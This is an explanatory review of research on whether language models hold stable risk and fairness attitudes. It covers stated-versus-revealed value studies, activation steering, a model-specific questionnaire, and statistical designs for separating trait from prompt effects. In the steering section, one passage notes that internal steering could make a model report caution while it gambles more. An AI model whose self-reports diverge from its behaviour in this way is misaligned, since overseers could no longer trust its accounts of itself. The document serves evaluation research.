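In a risk scenario, the model chooses between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and one version adds that most players have recently chosen the gamble. Both options are worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser has no preference between them and could reasonably go along with the other players.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Studies like this need a way to handle models that give no clear preference.

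Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in 24 models. The models first compared 16 values, such as privacy and justice, two at a time. They then faced 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served some values at the expense of others. This gave two rankings of the values for every model, one from its stated priorities and one from its choices. The researchers compared three ways of asking:

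| Stated priorities | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one value | Must pick one action | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one action | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

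Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in the first two rows. Its apparent consistency rose because the method ignores neutral answers, so the ranking of stated priorities in the second row came only from comparisons in which Llama favored one value. When a model must choose between two values it ranks equally, its answer adds noise to the ranking.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect because some models then rarely chose an action. A model that stayed neutral in 95% of the dilemmas would leave only 150 choices for ranking 16 values. The low correlations in the last row may only reflect this shortage of choices, so they don't show that models act against their principles.

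Whether a test should force a model to choose depends on how the model will be used. An automated system that must always approve or reject a loan should be tested with forced choices. If a system can pass a difficult case to a person, the test should allow it to decline to choose and count those refusals as part of its behaviour.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely made the choices match the ranking better and often made them match it worse, including for all the Claude models. Stating a principle in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it when choosing.

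### Changing a model's internal state

All these studies compare answers to different prompts, and a questionnaire may put a model in a different state than a game does. In a second study, from October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this with activation steering, which changes the model's internal state directly without changing the prompt.

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, and these lists are its internal state. To build a steering direction, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people. They average the internal states for each set and subtract one average from the other. With lists of only three numbers, if the averages were (5, 2, 1) for the bold set and (3, 2, 1) for the cautious set, the difference would be (2, 0, 0), and boldness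 would correspond to an increase in the first number.

Adding this direction to the model's internal state while it answers should make the model bolder, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious. The effect of steering is the difference between the answers in these two conditions. Researchers can apply the same change while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game.

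Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open-weight models, one each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 families. They built steering directions from four kinds of source, using nine methods. They measured the effect on the card and balloon games, on DOSPERT, and on a personality questionnaire scored for the traits typical of risk-takers. The table gives median effects, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted only effects more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

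| Source of the direction | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Descriptions of personality that do not mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering directions built from descriptions of people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed choices in none of the 40 combinations for the games, even when the steering was up to eight times as strong. Directions built from a model's own choices changed its play in all 16 combinations, so steering can change choices in these games. This makes the lack of effect here more informative than the persona result, where nothing showed that choices in the card game could be changed.

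The instructions seem to be an exception, since they changed play in 11 of 16 combinations and self-reports in 24 of 32. But one instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which could make it favour large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the direction that matched surface features such as quantity and task wording, only 32% of the effect on the games remained, which was too little to count. This correction may be too strict, because players take more risk in both games by choosing a larger number.

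### One risk disposition or several?

In these models, self-reports and gambling responded to largely separate internal directions. The game directions kept 92% to 97% of their effect on play after everything they shared with the questionnaire directions was removed. This is evidence against a single internal quantity controlling both self-reports and gambling, because changing such a quantity should change both.

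The researchers also combined the two kinds of direction. When both pushed towards risk or both towards caution, play and self-report moved together 91% of the time. When the researchers reversed one of the two, play and self-report moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it report more caution while it gambles more.

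Choices in the two games did not reflect a single disposition either. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Frey and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers also hardly agree with their task choices.

The 7% may have another explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues built the direction from a model's card choices by comparing decks on which it would turn many cards with decks on which it would turn few. Those decks presumably differ in how good the odds are, so the direction may make a deck look more favourable instead of making the model more willing to take risks. This might not carry over to the balloon game, which has no deck. The controls for surface features left 74% of the effect in place, but they covered wording, quantities and answer formats, not the odds.

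Separate directions for self-report and behaviour also don't rule out a link between the two across models. Training could make a model both describe itself as cautious and act cautiously, even if researchers can change each separately. Ouyang and colleagues found that models that called themselves more risk-loving invested more.

Training can also link what models say about themselves with what they choose. In Wang and colleagues' study, training on lotteries changed DOSPERT answers about finance. Dhoot and colleagues changed two Qwen models' gambles by training them on the description of a character. Steering with a description did not change choices in the games, but the models and tasks were different.

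The steering results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers outside the leading developers cannot steer the largest proprietary models, because steering requires access to their internals. The two games are also similar. In both, the model answers with one number and has no chance to reason first. A model that reasons could write down that it is cautious and then consider this when it decides, which would connect its self-description to its choice in a way that this experiment could not detect.

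### A questionnaire written for models

The gap might also exist because questionnaires written for people leave out behaviour on which models differ, such as how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such behaviour and gave them 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers grouped into five traits, which 100 of the items measured reliably.

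The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these answers for the same five traits. The table shows how well the models' self-reports matched the ratings.

| Trait | High scorers | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Add preambles, disclaimers and offers of help | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and structure their answers | 0.18 |
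| Boldness | Are original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Deference | Stay within the request and withhold judgement | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 |

The average is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings cannot explain the result for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Even for verbosity, the interval includes zero, and self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

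With 25 models, the study could still have missed a moderate correlation for any one trait. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The question format may also matter. Models' rankings on items that asked for agreement with a statement were unrelated to their rankings on items that offered a choice of responses to a scenario, although both covered the same behaviour. None of the five traits is willingness to accept gambles, so the study cannot settle whether models that report more risk taking also gamble more. It does weaken the explanation that models' self-reports differ from their behaviour because the questions were designed for people.

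Three language models also rated the answers and agreed fairly well with the human panel (0.51 on average). For responsiveness, however, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings and at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was barely significant and comes from a single test. But an evaluator who had checked the questionnaire only against other models' ratings would have concluded that it measured responsiveness well.

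## Designing a study that separates trait from prompt effects

Contreras compared two methods on 25 models, but only for everyday assistant behaviour. Other studies cover several domains with one method, or dozens of wordings of one lottery. A model's score depends on the domain, the method and the wording, so an evaluator has to vary all three in the same study to attribute the score to a trait.

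### The procedure

Both traits need definitions that work in every domain. *ALIGN* defines risk aversion by how much outcomes vary, which applies equally well to patients and to savings. Fairness is harder to define, but one workable measure is how much total benefit a model gives up to keep shares equal. For example, a clinic might be able to give two patients five pain-free months each, or give one of them four months and the other ten. A model that picks the equal split gives up four months in total, just as a risk-averse model gives up some expected benefit to reduce variation. Coin tosses are less suitable for measuring fairness because they are gambles as well as fair procedures, and a model could avoid them for either reason.

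A full design might look like this:

| Element | Amount | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Risk aversion and preference for equal shares | A general habit that would pass for either trait |
| Domains | Medicine, finance and disaster relief | An attitude to one subject, such as money |
| Methods | Questionnaire and choices, in separate sessions | Agreement that comes from the answer format or from earlier answers |
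| Problems | Ten per trait, domain and method | A reaction to one famous or odd problem |
| Wordings | Twelve templates, the same in every domain | A quirk of one phrasing |
| Keys and order | Every problem twice, with the key reversed or the options swapped | A lean towards one end of the scale, one label or one position |
| Repeats | Three runs of every prompt | Random variation that looks like an effect of wording |
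| Models | At least 30, from many developers | An order that arose by chance |

This comes to 2 × 3 × 2 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 3 = 8,640 answers per model, or 259,200 for 30 models. The total is large but close to the 258,097 answers Contreras collected for the 25-model questionnaire study.

In the medical questionnaire, a forward-keyed item for risk aversion might be "I would recommend the predictable treatment even if its average result were worse". Its reverse-keyed partner would be "I would recommend the treatment with the better average result even if it were less predictable".

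Six of the twelve templates should describe the outcomes as gains, and the other six should describe the same outcomes as losses. Every domain needs both kinds, or an effect of loss wording could be mistaken for an effect of the domain. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to score texts, Kishore (2026) recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection. Paraphrases that change the task exaggerate the effect of wording, while near-identical ones hide it.

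The choice problems should state the odds, so that a model that estimates higher risks in medicine does not look more risk-averse there. The evaluator should record refusals as a separate category. The evaluator should decide in advance which models to include and what would justify dropping one, because dropping a model after seeing the results can turn a mixed pattern into a perfect one.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

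In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for interpreting such data. Researchers measure every trait with every method and tabulate the correlations between all the measures. For language models, each correlation shows whether models that score high on one measure also score high on another.

This example is a small invented study with four measures. The medical measures are questionnaires and the financial ones are choices between options. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are when the evaluator repeats it.

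| | Risk, medicine | Fairness, medicine | Risk, finance | Fairness, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, medicine | (0.85) | | | |
| Fairness, medicine | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Risk, finance | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Fairness, finance | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to workplace assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. The reliabilities should be highest, followed by the correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. Here those correlations are 0.60 for risk and 0.55 for fairness. They exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.20 and 0.25) and by different methods (0.10 and 0.15). This pattern supports two separate traits, because a model's caution in the medical questionnaire predicts its caution in the financial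 choices but only weakly predicts its fairness.

Now suppose the same study had produced these numbers:

| | Risk, medicine | Fairness, medicine | Risk, finance | Fairness, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, medicine | (0.85) | | | |
| Fairness, medicine | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Risk, finance | 0.10 | 0.05 | (0.85) | |
| Fairness, finance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The reliabilities have not changed, so a study that only repeated its tests would show no difference. But models that score high on risk in the questionnaire now also score high on fairness there, while risk scores in medicine hardly predict risk scores in finance. The scores mainly reflect how each model responds to a format.

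They could also reflect how each model responds to a subject, since this small study used questionnaires only for medicine and choices only for finance. The full design avoids this by using both methods in all three domains, which gives 12 measures and 66 correlations. Twelve of those correlations are between measures of the same trait that differ in both domain and method, so they are the least likely to result from a shared format or subject.

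### Has anyone filled in such a matrix?

No published study appears to have separated trait from prompt effects for risk aversion and fairness. The closest large dataset covers ordinary benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety tests and labelled each test with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal.

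Pairs of tests ranked the models more similarly if they shared a concept, but sharing a format had about twice the effect (regression coefficients of 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format). The effect of a shared concept disappeared when the researchers distinguished tests only by whether another language model scored them. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal. These results resemble the second invented matrix, but the benchmarks did not cover every combination of concept and format, so the comparison separates the two less cleanly than Campbell and Fiske intended.

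*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) comes closer to the design needed here. It scores both models and people on ten values, using a 40-item questionnaire and choices in everyday scenarios. Ten values measured by two methods are enough for a matrix of 190 correlations. However, the values are broad ones from psychology and do not include willingness to gamble.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for evaluating language models in general. Its columns are direct questions, paraphrases, translations and personas. Its rows are alignment (how close a model's answers are to a target), pluralism (whether the model can represent opposing views) and robustness. The cells contain metric names but no data.

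Paraphrases and translations belong in the framework's columns, but its rows are a poor fit for risk and fairness. Robustness is how much answers change when the method changes, so it describes the methods' effect and is not a separate trait. The framework also excludes arithmetic tasks, so it is awkward to use for lotteries with stated odds.

One of its metrics, the linguistic divergence score, shows why a noise baseline needs care. The score divides the average distance between a model's answers in different languages by the average distance of its English paraphrases from their centre. Sakhawat and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as meaning that translation matters no more than paraphrasing. But the distance between languages is calculated from averages over paraphrases, and averaging reduces noise. If language has no effect and the noise is normally distributed, the expected score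 is about √(2/(*V* − 1)), where *V* is the number of paraphrases per language. That is 1 with three paraphrases but 0.5 with nine, so a score of 1 can mean no effect of language in one study and a definite effect in another.

Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the matrix would be expensive, which is probably why researchers have usually varied one or two things at a time.

### How much of a score belongs to the model

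A matrix shows which measures agree. Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into parts called variance components, which researchers can use to work out how many domains and wordings a study needs. Educational researchers use the theory for exams with several examiners.

Suppose the score is the share of problems in which a model makes the cautious choice, from 0 to 1. These components are invented:

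| Source of variation | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.04 | Some models are more cautious everywhere |
| Model by domain | 0.03 | Some models are especially cautious in medicine, others in finance |
| Model by wording | 0.05 | A wording makes some models more cautious than it makes others |
| Residual | 0.08 | Everything else, including random variation between runs |

The model component of 0.04 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20, so models' overall levels of caution typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points. If the evaluator averages each model's scores over *n*d domains and *n*w wordings, the share of the variation in those averages that comes from stable differences between models is

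*G* = *σ*²model / (*σ*²model + *σ*²model×domain/*n*d + *σ*²model×wording/*n*w + *σ*²residual/(*n*d*n*w))

Averaging a model's choices across prompts does not change the variance component due to the model, but it shrinks the others. With four wordings, for example, the effects of individual wordings partly cancel and contribute a quarter as much variance as they would with one.

| Domains | Wordings | Model by domain | Model by wording | Residual | *G* |
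|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.71 |

With one domain and one wording, 80% of the variation between models does not come from a general disposition. Using twelve wordings raises *G* considerably, but with only three domains *G* cannot exceed 0.80, because adding wordings does not reduce the 0.010 of variance from the domains.

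Repeating the same prompt helps much less. Suppose half the residual is random variation between runs. Ten runs of one prompt would then raise *G* from 0.20 to 0.24, while one run of each of ten wordings would raise it to 0.48. Kishore illustrates this with simulated data on language models grading students' writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.93), but the equivalent of *G* was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

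*G*, which Kishore calls the generalizability coefficient, applies when the evaluator wants to rank models. A separate dependability coefficient applies when the level of caution matters, and it also counts shifts that affect all models equally. If moving between domains adds a variance of 0.06 and changing the wording adds 0.02, the denominator grows by 0.06/3 + 0.02/12 ≈ 0.022 with three domains and twelve wordings. The coefficient then falls from 0.71 to 0.51. The same data can therefore be precise enough to identify the more cautious of two models but not to measure how cautious either one is.

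The calculation also depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. *G* treats the three domains as a sample from many, but a buyer who will use the model only for medicine, finance and disaster relief does not need to generalise to others. For that buyer, the 0.010 from the domains counts as part of what the study measures, and the coefficient rises to 0.05/0.056 ≈ 0.89. This higher figure applies only to those three domains, so it is not evidence of a general risk attitude.

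Estimates of the components are uncertain, especially with few domains. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models' average severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies this method to prompts and models, calculates the final coefficients from the whole range of plausible component values so that they reflect this uncertainty.

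### A stable difference that is not a risk attitude

A high *G* means that some tendency of the model persists across domains and wordings, but that tendency need not be its risk attitude. Kishore built a hidden flaw into the simulated graders that made them give longer texts higher marks than human graders did. Neither the reliability checks nor the usual measures of agreement with people revealed the flaw, because all the graders shared it.

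A tendency to choose high numbers would have the same effect in a questionnaire without reversed items. Capability would too, because a stronger model may calculate expected values correctly in every domain and look consistently risk-neutral, while a weaker one may make the same mistakes everywhere. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark results are often stand-ins for model size. Desai and colleagues report a similar problem with one widely used test of social bias, whose model rankings were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

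An evaluator can check for this by adding a short test of arithmetic and comprehension based on the same scenarios. Suppose caution in medicine correlates at 0.50 with caution in finance, and both correlate at 0.70 with scores on this test. The correlation that remains between models of equal ability, known as the partial correlation, is

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.01/0.51 ≈ 0.02

Ability could then explain nearly all the agreement between medicine and finance. The behaviour would still be real, since a buyer could rely on the more capable models to be more cautious, but it would be misleading to say the models have different risk attitudes.

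### How many models are enough?

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation *r* is to convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert the results back. For a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 56 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

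If a study of six models finds a correlation of 0.5 between two domains, the true correlation could be almost anything, even a fairly strong negative one, where models that are cautious in one domain tend to be bold in the other. A study of twenty-five models can usually show that a correlation this size is positive, but not whether it is weak or strong.

Interpreting the matrix means comparing correlations with one another, which takes more models than showing that a single correlation is positive. With 30 models, the 0.60 in the first invented matrix has an interval from 0.31 to 0.79, and the 0.20 has an interval from −0.17 to 0.52. These intervals overlap, so even a pattern that looks this clear might be due to chance. Averaging the several correlations of each kind in the full design helps a little, but they all come from the same models, so 30 models is a bare minimum.

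Models from one family share training data and methods, so five versions of Llama provide less evidence than five unrelated models. In the extreme case where all the models in a family behave identically, 25 models from five families provide only as much information as five models, and the interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from −0.68 to 0.96. Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of the same model as separate respondents, so their 56 models probably provide less information than 56 unrelated models would.

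Desai and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole families. Many times over, they drew families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result to see how much it varied. Contreras left out each developer in turn and checked whether the conclusions changed. Either method works for a study of risk if the study includes enough families.

Models may also be too similar to rank, however many are tested. If the model component in the invented example were 0.01 instead of 0.04, *G* with three domains and twelve wordings would be 0.38. This could easily happen with current models on simple lotteries, since most choose the option with the higher expected value. The evaluator should report each model's level of caution, with an interval, alongside *G*. If the levels are nearly equal and the intervals are narrow, the models share an attitude.

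### How the published studies compare

The main studies of risk each cover part of the design:

| Study | Models | Domains or topics | Methods | Wordings | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 | Many areas of life, not compared with one another | Questionnaires and choice tasks | One per item | From no reversed items to half |
| Sun and colleagues | 6 | Navigation, triage, investment | One task per domain | No rewording reported | None reported |
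| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | Investment | Choices | Three, for seven of the models | Every menu in both orders |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | 6 | Outbreak, reserve fund, storm, wildfire | Choices | Gains and losses, with some paraphrases | Random option order |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 9 | A token game and 13 stories | Choices | 68 variants of one problem, for four models | Random option order in most tasks |

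None of these studies measures a fairness preference alongside risk. Only Meyer and colleagues use both questionnaires and choices, but they do not compare domains. The studies that compare domains or topics use a single method in each.

These differences help explain how Sun and colleagues can report consistent risk attitudes while Meyer and colleagues report that apparent profiles are mostly response bias. Sun and colleagues asked whether models rank in the same order from one domain to another. Meyer and colleagues asked whether a model's answers remain consistent when half the items are reversed. A model that consistently leans toward one end of the response scale could pass the first test and fail the second.

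In Sun and colleagues' study, a habit of giving high danger ratings would make a model's decisions look bold in every task. The triage scale adds to the effect because its higher numbers mean less urgent care. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is most stable within one type of instrument, and the danger rating is the same type of question in every task. So this habit could plausibly have helped keep the models' ranking similar across tasks.

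The two sets of models also differ. Most of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested are open-weight and have 70 billion parameters or fewer, while Sun and colleagues tested six developers' leading models from 2025. A few large models may simply have more consistent risk attitudes than dozens of small ones.

A small change to Sun and colleagues' study could help decide between these explanations. In half the trials, the model would rate how safe the situation is instead of how dangerous. Suppose a model gives an average danger rating of 70 and an average safety rating of 50 for the same situations. The two should add up to 100, so the model's ratings are too high by (70 + 50 − 100)/2 = 10 points, and its corrected danger rating is 60. The triage levels could also have names instead of numbers. If the models kept their order after these changes, a tendency to give high numbers could not explain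 that order.

The sample would still include only six models, which is enough to find a striking exception, such as Grok 4, but too few to tell whether such exceptions are rare.

### When inconsistency is good judgement

The discussion so far has counted a change between domains as evidence against a trait, but Mikaelson and colleagues point out that consistency may be undesirable if different contexts call for different attitudes to risk. Someone might reasonably gamble with spare savings and refuse the same odds with a patient's life. On this view, a model that made the same choice in both cases would be overlooking a relevant difference, and a low consistency score could be a sign of good judgement.

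The more a model's choices depend on context, the less a controlled test can predict what it will do in a new context, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge.

The objection applies less to rankings than to levels. If every model is more cautious with patients than with savings, the shift is an effect of the domain and not of any one model, so it lowers the dependability coefficient but not *G*. Good judgement can lower *G* only if models differ in whether or how they adapt to the context. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues' stories made Claude Opus 5 more cautious but not Claude Sonnet 5.

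To find out whether such a shift is justified, the evaluator has to change the details of a problem one at a time. People who know the domain are best placed to decide which changes should affect a model's choice, and they have to do so before they see any of the models' answers. If they disagree about a change, a model's response to it cannot count for or against that model.

Psychologists have a long-running debate about how far irrelevant details sway people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. A test for models can include details of this kind next to ones that should affect the decision. Here are invented results for two models offered a financial gamble, in percentage points of change in how often they choose the safe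 option:

| Change to the problem | Expected effect | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss would cost the client their home | More cautious | +30 | +12 |
| Insurance would repay any loss within a month | Less cautious | −25 | +9 |
| The adviser's office smells of cinnamon | None | 0 | −11 |
| The client's bank has a different name | None | +1 | +14 |

Only model S shows good judgement, although a simple consistency score would favour model T. S responds in the right direction to the two details that matter and ignores the others. T reacts about as much to a bank's name as to the loss of a home, and it becomes more cautious when insurance removes the danger. The score would favour T because, ignoring direction, T changes by 11.5 points on average and S by 14.

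The size of a change in a model's choices matters as well as its direction. A model that refuses every gamble as soon as the prompt mentions a home is right to become more cautious but may be too cautious. The evaluator can vary the loss in steps, from a week's income to a year's, and check that caution rises gradually.

Some philosophers and psychologists answer the experiments on smells and noises by redefining character traits to allow for the situation. The same idea suggests a stricter test for models. The evaluator would use the results from medicine and finance to estimate how a model's caution depends on features such as the size of the loss, whether it is reversible and who bears it, then use that estimate to predict the model's choices in disaster relief. If the estimate predicts those choices better than the model's average caution does, the model is following a stable rule, even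 though its level of caution differs between domains. If it doesn't, the evaluator would need other evidence to call the differences good judgement.
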